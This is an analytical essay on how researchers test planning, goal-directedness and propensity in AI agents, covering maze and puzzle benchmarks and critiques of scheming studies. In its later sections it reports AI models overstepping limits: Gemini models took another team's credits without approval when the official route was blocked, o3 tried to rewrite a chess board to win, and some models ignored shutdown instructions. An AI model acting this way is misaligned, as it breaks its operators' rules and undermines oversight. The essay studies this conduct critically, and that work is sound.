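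Language-model agents can also write their plans down, so weak latent planning wouldn't prevent them from carrying out long tasks. Hanna and Ameisen worry mainly about plans an agent doesn't write down, because people monitoring its text would miss them. They found little complex planning of this kind in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Planning increased with model size in their tests, so this result is weak evidence about larger or newer models.

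## Language-model agents in grid worlds, with the goal in view and hidden

In a study presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Arghal and colleagues tested a language model on mazes. The model was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and the mazes were square grids of 7 to 15 squares a side. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, with A for the agent, G for the goal and # for a wall. At each turn, the model wrote out its reasoning, moved up, down, left or right, and then received the updated grid. Because the goal was always in view, the model could make a new plan at every move without remembering anything.

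### Walking to a goal in plain view

Arghal and colleagues used five grid sizes and six wall densities, from an empty room to a maze with no loops. They generated ten grids for each combination and ran the agent ten times on each grid. They stopped any run that reached 1.5 times the length of the shortest route.

The researchers' main measure was accuracy, the share of moves that were optimal, meaning that they began a shortest route from the agent's current square. For example, if the shortest route takes 10 moves and the agent takes one wrong step and comes back, it makes 12 moves. Eleven of them are optimal, because going back is the best move from the wrong square, so its accuracy is 92%. The researchers also measured how much the agent's choices varied between runs and how much its mix of choices differed from an optimal player's.

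Accuracy fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in empty rooms to 66.6% in mazes. The agent's choices also became more variable as the grids got harder. We would expect this from an agent that pursues the goal but has limited ability.

A much simpler agent could match some of these results. In an empty room, every step toward the goal is optimal, so a stimulus-bound agent that always moved closer to the G would score 100%. The mazes are more informative because the right route may first lead away from the goal. But most squares in a corridor have only two ways out, so an agent that set off correctly could get many moves right by not turning round. Accuracy at the junctions alone would be a better measure of planning.

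The researchers also reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which changes the length of the shortest route. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes made a significant difference to the agent's performance. This is good evidence that the agent wasn't relying on, for example, a general preference for moving right. But it could still have been following the rule "move closer to the G", which works equally well on a rotated grid.

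### A key with nothing to open

Three other grids contained a key. In one of them, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent succeeded in all 100 runs. On the way to the key, 98.6% of its moves were optimal. A rule of always moving closer to the goal would not explain this, because the agent had to fetch the key first.

But the prompt already included the rule that keys unlock doors, and instructions to go to the key, pick it up and then go to the door if a door blocks the path. This agent could follow those instructions, whereas the agent in the flat has to work out that the key is worth taking.

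In the second grid, which had no door, the agent picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of them. Of its non-optimal moves, 75% went toward the key. The 17% and the 75% partly measure the same thing, because a three-square detour to the key adds three non-optimal moves toward it. The moves back don't count as errors, because they are the best moves from the agent's new position. It would also help to know how often a careless move brings the agent closer to the key by chance.

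The third grid had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Doing so didn't lengthen its route, so this was a tie-break rather than a mistake. The agent succeeded in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% on a matching grid without one, a difference that could easily be chance.

If the agent had no other preference, we would expect it to take each route half the time. But an agent that preferred to start by going right would collect every key on the right. The researchers could check for this by counting how often the agent took the same route in the matching grid without a key. Instead, they report that the squares visited with and without the key overlapped by 65.6% on average. Two runs without a key might differ as much, since the model chooses partly at random.

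These tests are the study's closest thing to a habit test, because the key is a cue that usually leads to progress and the researchers removed the reason to take it. But they didn't first train the agent to use keys and then make the keys useless, as a devaluation experiment would. They could come closer by giving the agent twenty grids in which it needed the key, keeping those runs in the prompt, and removing the door from the next grid. If the agent then picked up the key more often than one without this practice, the practice would be the likely cause.

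The prompt offers an alternative to Arghal and colleagues' conjecture that associations from training drew the agent to the key. It described the use of keys at length and included an example grid with both a key and a door, so the agent may have expected to need one. Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the object's name and leaving out the description:

| Object in a grid with no door | Prompt explains that it opens doors | Prompt does not explain it |
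|---|---|---|
| Called a "key" | The existing test | Attraction would point to the training text |
| Given a made-up name | Attraction would point to the prompt | The agent should ignore it |

### Was the wrong move right on the agent's own map?

An agent may make a wrong move because it is mistaken about where things are. To look for such mistakes, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the model's activity just before it began to reason. Given the coordinates of a square, a probe classified it as the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or a position outside the grid. They then combined the answers into what they call a *cognitive map*.

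On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe correctly identified 39.1% of squares and a small neural network 75.7%. The second figure is weaker evidence, because a more complex probe can compute more of the answer itself. The decoded maps often marked several squares near the goal as the goal and missed many walls. Still, the square rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the real one, even on the largest grids.

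Suppose the goal is three squares above the agent, but the decoded map puts it two squares up and one to the right. Moving right is wrong in the real grid but right on the map. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves were right on its decoded map. The share depended heavily on the number of walls:

| Wall density | Moves that were right in the real grid | Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
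|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (maze) | 66.6% | 37.4% |

The decoded maps therefore explain the agent's errors best where it made few of them. In the mazes, a third of its moves were wrong, and most of those were also wrong according to the decoded map.

Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures may come from inaccurate beliefs about the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Their other figures make this less certain. On the smallest grids, the published percentages imply that 27 of every 1,000 moves were wrong in the real grid, and 13 of those were right on the decoded map. But 99 moves were wrong on the decoded map, and 86 of those were right in the real grid. So when the two disagreed, the agent's move fitted the real grid far more often than the map. On the largest grids, these disagreements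 split about evenly, at 131 moves to 128.

If the agent were acting on the decoded map, its moves should fit the map better than the real grid, but they did not. The researchers suggest this is because they lost information by reducing each blurry map to a single goal and a single agent position. When they allowed three, five or ten likely positions for each, the moves did fit the maps better. But allowing more positions makes more moves count as right, whatever the agent believes. A fairer comparison would use the same number of random positions close to the true ones. Some of the errors in the maps may also come from the probe rather than the model.

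The researchers trained another decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. Using activity from before the reasoning, the best version got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. Random guesses among four directions would get five in a row right 0.1% of the time, but agents often keep walking in the same direction. If each move repeated the one before it 60% of the time, a decoder that predicted a straight line after the first move would get all five right in 0.415 × 0.6⁴, or about 5% of cases. Much of the result could therefore come from knowing roughly which way the agent would go.

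After the reasoning, the decoder predicted the next move more accurately, at 66.5%, but did worse on sequences of five or more moves. The accuracy of the decoded maps also fell, from about 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the general layout to the next action. By the end of its reasoning, the model has usually chosen a move in writing, so decoding that move from its activity is poor evidence of latent planning.

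To test whether this activity controlled the agent's moves, the researchers made pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and in the best move. They then copied activity from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying activity at a single layer changed the chosen move in none of 456 attempts. The move changed only when they copied every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model gave its answer. As in the rhyming experiments, replacing every layer at the text is much like changing the prompt, so this doesn't show that the agent used the map that the probes decoded.

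### The same world in fog

In an experiment reported in an appendix, Arghal and colleagues hid the goal. The agent saw an outline of the grid with most squares covered by fog. It could see up to three squares away, unless a wall blocked its view, and any square it had seen stayed uncovered. The prompt also included the agent's earlier positions and moves, so it didn't have to remember the layout.

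GPT-OSS-20B did poorly. It revisited squares needlessly, ran into walls, and walked toward dead ends it had already seen. Neither asking it to reason at greater length nor adding its earlier reasoning to the prompt helped. The researchers noticed that its reasoning was almost entirely about the next step from its current square and hardly ever about its past moves. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading commercial model at the time, had the same problems, except that the researchers never saw it run into walls.

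Arghal and colleagues suspect that the models hadn't been trained on similar problems and that training in mathematics and programming didn't carry over to mazes. They set the condition aside because they couldn't distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness, a problem that capability-adjusted measures of goal-directedness are meant to address. The result is a useful warning about how such agents can fail, but it is weak evidence about current systems because the appendix gives no success rates and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

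Fog also tests more than planning toward a known goal, because the agent has to decide where to look. Suppose it can enter either of two rooms. The small one is 3 steps away and has 2 hidden squares, and the large one is 5 steps away in the other direction and has 8. The goal is equally likely to be in any of the 10 squares, and the agent can see a whole room from its doorway. We can work out how many steps it will take, on average, to find the goal:

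Small room first: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (3 + 3 + 5) = 9.4

Large room first: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (5 + 5 + 3) = 6.6

The agent should skip the nearer room, even though it may have to come back later. That return could look like needless backtracking, so a researcher who wants to count bad moves when the goal is hidden has to compare the agent with a player that searches as well as possible. Walking into a known dead end is easier to judge, because the agent has already seen that the goal isn't there.

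### Games that never state the goal

The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) built *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of puzzle games, to test AI agents. The agent has to discover the goal. At each turn, it sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. It can use a few buttons, undo its last move or click on a square, depending on the game. The official prompt gives the agent only the statement "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and instructions on how to reply. It doesn't explain the controls or the objective.

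*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes one of the games, FT09, in which small patterned tiles show which neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. The player has to work this out by clicking and watching what changes. The screen may show everything needed for the solution, but the player doesn't know which arrangement will win.

The goal is completely unknown only at first. The designers made the first level of each game easy to serve as a tutorial, and they accept that a player may sometimes win it by luck. A player who has won once has seen a winning position. According to *Schema* (2026), later levels recombine what the player has learned into harder puzzles. From the second level on, the agent mostly has to apply a goal it has inferred to a layout it has never seen.

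The designers also excluded numbers, letters and familiar objects such as keys, so an agent can't use the association that may have misled GPT-OSS-20B.

An agent scores points only for levels it completes, and it scores less if it uses more moves than people do. To get the score for a level, divide the human number of moves by the agent's number and square the result. If a person needs 10 moves and the agent needs 20, the agent scores 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with six levels, the first carries 1/21 of the total, or 4.8%.

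When the Foundation released the games in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In six-level games, an agent could reach that score by matching people on the first level of about one game in ten and completing nothing else. The Foundation says people can solve every game, meaning at least two of the ten people who tried each one completed it.

Two later models still scored below 1% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2% in July (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). These scores are for private games played with the standard *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game and determines what the model can keep from one turn to the next.

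The harness greatly affects the score. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. Another harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning and summarised long histories, and with it Astra's best score was 99.9%. Even with extra reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7%, compared with 35.2% on the standard harness. Much of its apparent difficulty with unknown goals therefore came from losing track of what it had already worked out.

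OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) raised this problem before Astra's release. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official harness and 38.3% when it kept its reasoning. That is nearly a fivefold increase, so these scores probably come from a different comparison than the one in which OpenAI's scores tripled. But adding the earlier reasoning to the prompt didn't help GPT-OSS-20B in Arghal's fogged grids, so memory was probably not its only problem.

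### What a high score can come from

An agent can win some games by trying moves until something works. The preview version of *ARC-AGI-3* ranked agents mainly by how many levels they completed. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that agents could take up to 96,000 steps in each of the preview's private games. With so many steps, a program that records which positions it has reached and which moves it has tried might find a winning position without any information about the goal.

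Blind search is much less likely to succeed in the full version. The Foundation's test runs end an agent's attempt at a level after about five times as many moves as a human usually needs, and the squared score penalises extra moves. On the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, so blind search is a poor explanation of its success.

Familiarity with this type of puzzle is harder to exclude. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the games' format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. It also reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning in which the player has to find hidden rules. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, much less on Witness than on *ARC-AGI-3*. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common elements before making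 a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games, though the results can't show what training data Anthropic used.

An agent can recognise a puzzle and still need to plan its solution, just as a person who knows many board games can guess the aim of a new one but still has to work out how to win. Astra's notes suggest that it did some of this planning. In one game it wrote an ordered list of changes to make to two mechanisms, one of which it had to lengthen and later shorten. Researchers could test whether such a list guides the agent by changing one item and seeing whether the agent makes the altered move, notices the error, or ignores the list.

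The score can't separate planning from exploration because it counts every move, whether the agent makes it to learn the rules or to carry out a plan. To estimate roughly how many moves the agent used to find out what to do, researchers could have it replay a level it has just won, with its notes intact, and count how many fewer moves it makes. Each game also has one fixed way to succeed, so these scores don't measure whether an agent would change course if winning became worthless.

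### Hiding, moving and devaluing the same goal

A better test would use one small world throughout and change one thing at a time. Suppose an agent starts in a hall with two rooms beyond it and can enter only one of them. The west room holds a "dax" worth 10 points, but its gate opens only for an agent carrying a "fep", an invented object that lies in an alcove off the hall. The east room is open and holds a "wug" worth 2 points. The agent loses a tenth of a point per step, so fetching the fep without needing it slightly lowers its score.

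In the *seen* version, the prompt shows the whole map when the agent chooses whether to fetch the fep. In the *hidden* version, the agent studies the map and writes a short note, which serves as its memory of the rooms after the researcher deletes the map. The agent doesn't know what will change, so a useful note has to record what each room holds.

Before the agent chooses, the researcher then tells it one of three things: the dax and the wug have swapped rooms, the dax is now worth nothing, or the wug has gone up to 3 points. The third is a control, because it doesn't affect the best choice. None of the three mentions the fep.

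| Situation at decision time | Agent that works out the consequences | Agent that always takes the fep, or follows its old plan | Agent that changes its choice after any news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map in view | Takes the fep | Takes the fep | Takes the fep |
| Map hidden | Takes the fep | Takes the fep | Takes the fep |
| Dax and wug swapped | Leaves it | Takes it | Leaves it |
| Dax worth nothing | Leaves it | Takes it | Leaves it |
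| Wug worth 3 | Takes it | Takes it | Leaves it |

In half of the layouts, the dax should start in the open room, so that swapping the prizes makes the fep necessary. The researcher would use new names and layouts each time and score only the agent's first choice, before any feedback. With 100 layouts in each situation, an agent that guessed would get 60 or more right only about 3% of the time.

The pattern of errors would also suggest why an agent failed. An agent that fails with the map in view can't solve the puzzle at all. If it fails only when the map is hidden, its notes are probably inadequate. If it fails only after the swap or the devaluation, it may be carrying out a plan it no longer has reason to follow. None of these versions requires a search, because the agent has seen where everything is. A separate version could test search by hiding the dax without telling the agent where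 it is, then comparing the agent's route with the best possible search.

Researchers could also alter the agent's memory, which is easier here than in the foraging network because the memory is a written note. They would swap the dax and the wug in the note and change nothing else. An agent that uses the note to work out what it needs should then leave the fep in the alcove. If the note also contains the instruction "fetch the fep", they would have to delete that line first, since the agent might just obey it. If the model keeps its hidden reasoning between turns, they would also have to turn that feature off, or the agent could remember the original map.

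## From a test result to a claim about capability

Suppose an agent makes the right choice in 90 of 100 new layouts of the hall with the dax and the fep. A researcher could use this score to make any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the agent can complete the task, that it can plan, that it tends to plan, or that its goal is to collect as many points as possible.

| Claim about the agent | Evidence it needs |
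|---|---|
| It can complete the task | More successes in new layouts than luck would explain |
| It can plan | Correct first choices after the route or the value of the outcome changes, or an intervention on a plan that changes behaviour as predicted |
| It tends to plan | How often it plans when nobody asks it to and an easier option is available |
| It has a particular goal | Its choices in situations where rival goals favour different actions |

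An agent with a high stored value for the key can complete its task without planning. An agent that can plan may still guess instead, and one that plans well may be pursuing a goal other than points. Success is better evidence about ability than failure is, because the test may hinder the agent. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on *ARC-AGI-3* when the software preserved its reasoning.

An agent may have a model of its world without using it to plan. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to handle a wide enough range of tasks must have such a model encoded in its policy. The proof doesn't show what the agent uses the model for, and it covers only worlds the agent can observe completely.

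### What long-task scores measure

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's *time horizon*. The 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every 7 months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

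A time horizon measures whether a model succeeds, not how it chooses its actions. Suppose two agents try to repair a program that would take a person two hours to fix. One works out what each change will do before making it. The other makes whatever change usually follows the error message it sees, runs the program, and reacts to the next message. If both programs work, the agents get the same credit.

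A time horizon can also grow without any improvement in planning. Suppose a task consists of many steps and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 34 steps. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it has the same chance of completing 69 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, although the agent may plan no further ahead than before.

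For some safety decisions, it makes no difference whether an agent plans or acts from habit. If the question is whether a model could break into a computer network, a break-in by habit does as much damage as a planned one. The difference matters when a decision depends on what the agent will do after conditions change. If the operator blocks the usual route, an agent acting from habit will probably get stuck, while one that plans may find another way. If the operator cancels the task because the result is no longer wanted, the agent acting from habit may be the one that carries on.

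### Comparing performance with measured skills

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how fully a model uses the skills it has. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Unlike the psychologists' definition, this one doesn't depend on what the outcome is now worth. Their measure is:

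GD = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of skills − random performance)

A score of 1 means the agent made full use of its skills, and 0 means it did no better than chance. An agent with poor skills can therefore score 1 on a task it does badly.

The researchers used a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the highest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors from that test to simulate how high its towers would be if it measured equally well while building.

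Suppose there are three blocks, 10, 8 and 7 cm high. The possible towers are 18, 17 and 15 cm high, so an agent that picks at random averages 16.67. To build the best tower, the agent mainly has to tell the 8 cm block from the 7 cm one. It gets them in the right order about 97% of the time if it averages four readings of each, and 83% of the time if it takes one. (We can ignore the small chance that the 10 cm block seems the shortest.) Now suppose the agent takes four readings when measuring is its only job but one when it also has to build:

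Full use of skills: 0.97 × 18 + 0.03 × 17 = 17.97

Actual performance: 0.83 × 18 + 0.17 × 17 = 17.83

GD = (17.83 − 16.67) ÷ (17.97 − 16.67) = 0.89

The agent took only a quarter of the readings and still scored 0.89, because the score depends on how much the missing effort worsened the agent's performance. If it had also taken only one reading in the separate test, it would have scored 1. The measure therefore relies on models making a full effort on small tasks. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and argue that their results support it.

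They tested eight models in March and April 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most didn't make full use of their skills. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall could be due to chance. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more readings. It didn't take them, and its towers were not the best it could have built.

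The measure separated skill from the use of skill. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers when told what to build, but no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement. They therefore scored lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose mistakes in the larger task were about what their separate skills predicted. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but the model still fell well short of what its skills allowed.

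A longer conversation might also make a model perform worse. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the separate skills one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the combined task, so length alone doesn't explain the shortfall.

Everitt and colleagues also counted how many readings a model took before it stopped on its own, much as psychologists measure how long people keep working for a shrinking reward. They acknowledge that this test of persistence can't distinguish habitual from deliberate behaviour, because a language model that has written the same command several times may get stuck repeating it, as the weaker models sometimes did. To help separate the two, a researcher could tell the model partway through that the height no longer matters. A model that was measuring for a reason should then stop, while one stuck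 in a loop might not.

The main score has a similar gap, because no one tested whether the models would stop building the tower if it became worthless. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt, so it would not show whether a model whose training rewarded short answers was effectively pursuing brevity. Newer models have since replaced all eight models tested, and the study excluded models that write long reasoning because they often made up the environment's replies.

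### Rival explanations for scheming

Claims about AI goals are most contentious in research on *scheming*, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers recorded impressive moments like this one but didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

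The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded the sessions with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. He also considered whether the apes simply kept signing more or less at random until they got what they wanted. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and only repeated a request for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in studies of scheming. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This shows that the model can hide what it knows, but the simplest explanation is that it followed instructions. In other studies, researchers told a model to pursue a goal at all costs and also told it to shut down. A model told to recommend one dessert and informed that another is better might waver in the same way as a model that sometimes ignores the shutdown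 instruction. If it did, ignoring that instruction would be weak evidence of a wish to survive.

They don't dismiss all the evidence. They accept that OpenAI's o3 often cheated in a study where models played chess against a strong program, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But that study also counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, and some of these may simply be bad moves. They praise an Anthropic experiment for its control condition, which differed only in whether the model had been led to expect retraining on the conversation.

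The same demand applies to tests of planning. An agent might move toward a useless key in a grid world because of its training text or its prompt. The told copy and forecast controls address the same kind of doubt about habits.

One objection is that models change every few months and scheming could do enormous harm, so researchers should report warning signs without waiting for every control. Summerfield and colleagues accept that early reports are sometimes justified, but reply that the severity of a possible outcome shouldn't affect how strong we judge the evidence to be. This seems right, and a company can still delay a release when the evidence of scheming is weak.

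### Being able to and being inclined to

*Capacity* is what an agent can do, and *propensity* is how readily it does it when it has a choice. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) measured propensity by giving ten models office tasks on a simulated computer, with the kind of controls that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that was normally against the rules.

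In one task, a cloud service was about to run short of credits. The agent could reduce the service's use of computing power and request more credits, or it could take credits from another team without the required approval. The prompt didn't mention this shortcut, so the agent had to find it among the files and tools. Taking the credits is an instrumental step, which interested the researchers because agents with very different goals might all find it useful to acquire resources or avoid being shut down.

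There were seven tasks in eight versions each, and every model did each version three times, for 1,680 runs in total. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The versions differed in one respect at a time, which shows what made the shortcut more attractive:

| Version | Compared with | Difference in shortcut rate |
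|---|---|---|
| Official route blocked | Official route open | +15.7 points |
| Shortcut permitted | Shortcut forbidden | +6.2 points |
| Rules vague | Rules clear | +4.8 points |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | Shortcut permitted and useful | −7.6 points |

Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. The last row is the most relevant to goal-directed action because the models took the shortcut less often when it no longer helped them. This resembles outcome devaluation, except that the models could read during the task about whether the shortcut was useful. A learned tendency to try whatever the files describe as a fix could produce the same difference. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

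A model that rarely takes the shortcut may still be able to take it. When the official route was blocked in the credits task, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. To find out whether it was able to make the transfer, a researcher could tell it to make one. A rate of zero also doesn't show that a model would never take the shortcut, because each model had only 21 runs with the official route blocked. A model that took the shortcut 13% of the time would have about a 5% chance of never taking it in 21 runs.

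Propensity also depends on the situation. In a follow-up, the researchers put the two Gemini models back into three of the tasks with the official route blocked, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18: a reminder to report problems instead of breaking the rules, a clear statement of the relevant rule, and an approved way to record that the task was blocked. A single figure for a model's propensity is therefore misleading unless it comes with the conditions of the test.

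Whether it matters more what a model can do or what it tends to do depends on the decision. If people may ask a model to help with an attack, its capacity to help matters even if it would never attack anyone unprompted. If a company wants to give an agent unsupervised access to its accounts, it needs to know how the agent behaves when the approved way of doing a task fails.

### Can behaviour reveal a goal?

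Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that an agent's goal isn't obvious from its behavior. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, something yellow, or relief from hunger, and all of these goals predict the same run. Researchers can always divide a goal more finely. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score only reflects how well the researcher's model fits the agent.

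In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues defined an agent as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is trying to maximise something. Suppose a mouse is looking for cheese, but a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Every move is then equally good at reaching the black hole, so a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one trying to get there. Whether the definition avoids this result depends on how researchers set up the problem. If a second mouse competes for the cheese, each mouse's best move also depends on the other's, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

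Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about looking for goals inside an agent. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another network to tell from the weights which task each had learned. It did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against the methods in the Sokoban studies, because comparing the raw weights of many separately trained networks is much harder than reading the activity of a single network.

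Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) conclude in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an AI system's past behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do next, even under generous assumptions. They assume that the system has a model of its world, knows exactly what its actions do in the conditions it has met, and always chooses the best action according to its model. They also assume, at first, that we know its goal.

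In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, who differ in ways that nobody records. Two types have good blood pressure and three don't. The hospital then starts giving everyone a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. Nobody has seen how the three types with poor blood pressure respond to A or B once it has improved, so the system could believe either of two things:

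| Patients | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| With the second drug, first belief | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| With the second drug, second belief | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Both beliefs fit everything the system has seen and done. If it holds the first, it will keep giving B, and if it holds the second, it will switch to A. But a system that gave B out of habit would keep giving B too, so we would also need to know whether it works out consequences at all.

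Without evidence from past behaviour, the system could believe that B is anywhere from 100 percentage points worse than A to 100 points better. Past behaviour narrows this range to between 40 points worse and 80 points better, so the system could still choose either treatment. The range is narrower if the new condition was common before or if we have seen the system in several settings, and can be narrow enough to rule out a choice. If we know only that something about patients' blood pressure will change, but not how, past behaviour doesn't rule anything out.

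The range widens if we are unsure of the system's goal. Suppose the system uses its own measure of health, and all we know is that when the official measure counts a patient as healthy, the system's measure agrees at least 90% of the time. The system could then believe that B is anywhere from 64 points worse to 82 points better. If we don't know how the two measures are related, we cannot rule out any part of the full range.

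### When a goal is a useful prediction

Many researchers reply that a goal doesn't have to be an object inside the agent. According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we are justified in describing a system as having beliefs and goals when this helps us predict what it does. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description is useful because it helps us predict what bears might do as the climate changes, regardless of what happens in their brains.

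On this view, the difference between wanting cheese and wanting something yellow matters only if it leads to different behaviour, and then a researcher can test it by putting cheese in one arm of the maze and a yellow sponge in the other. No experiment will settle every distinction, but a safety decision usually depends on only a few. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using goals as a practical tool, provided researchers state their assumptions and keep to settings where those assumptions are reasonable.

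A description that predicts an agent's behaviour in one set of tests may fail in others. The fraudster agents in the Animal-AI study behaved almost exactly like agents with object permanence until the reward moved out of sight. Similarly, "This agent acts as if it wants the meal" may be a good description until the meal spoils. A claim about an agent's goal is safest when it states the conditions in which that goal has predicted the agent's behaviour, especially if those conditions included attempts to prove the claim wrong.

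### Which part of the goal did the agent learn?

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment similar to the one with the yellow sponge on 108 agents. They trained 12 agents in small mazes to reach one object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which produced 96 more. An agent that always reaches the red cross may have learned to pursue red things, crosses, or only red crosses, and we can't tell which from its success in training.

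To find out, the researchers placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used 276 pairs of objects, including some with a colour and shapes that no agent had met in training, and ran 100 mazes per pair. They then gave each object a score for each agent, so that:

chance of choosing object 1 over object 2 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score 1 − score 2)))

Suppose training on the red cross leaves an agent with a value of 2 for crosses, 0.5 for red and 0 for everything else. A black cross then scores 2 and a red ring scores 0.5, so the agent goes to the black cross about 82% of the time. The researchers predicted which object an agent would choose more often in each pair, using scores fitted to the other pairs, and were right for about 90% of pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences in situations their training had never covered.

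Shape usually had more influence than colour. Crosses had the most and black the least. The reward in training didn't favour shape, since the agent had to reach an object with both features. The difference arose because some features were more *salient*, meaning easier for the network to pick up. Earlier research had found the same preference for shape in other networks of this type.

Agents trained on a second object also still valued features of the first, even when the second object had none of them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second object's new feature. For instance, an agent trained on a red ring and then a red cross could reach the cross by following the colour, without learning its shape. Testing the finished agent only on its latest task would miss these older preferences.

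Brown and Young trained each agent only once and used one type of network, so the order of the features may not carry over to other systems. The agents could also see the whole maze, and a learned attraction to crosses would be enough to produce their choices without planning toward an unseen goal.

The researchers then tried to predict preferences from training history alone, using a simple model of how training changes the value of each feature. They fitted this model to agents trained on one object, and it also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences. If such predictions also work for language models, developers could use a model's training history to decide which pairs of rival goals to test first.
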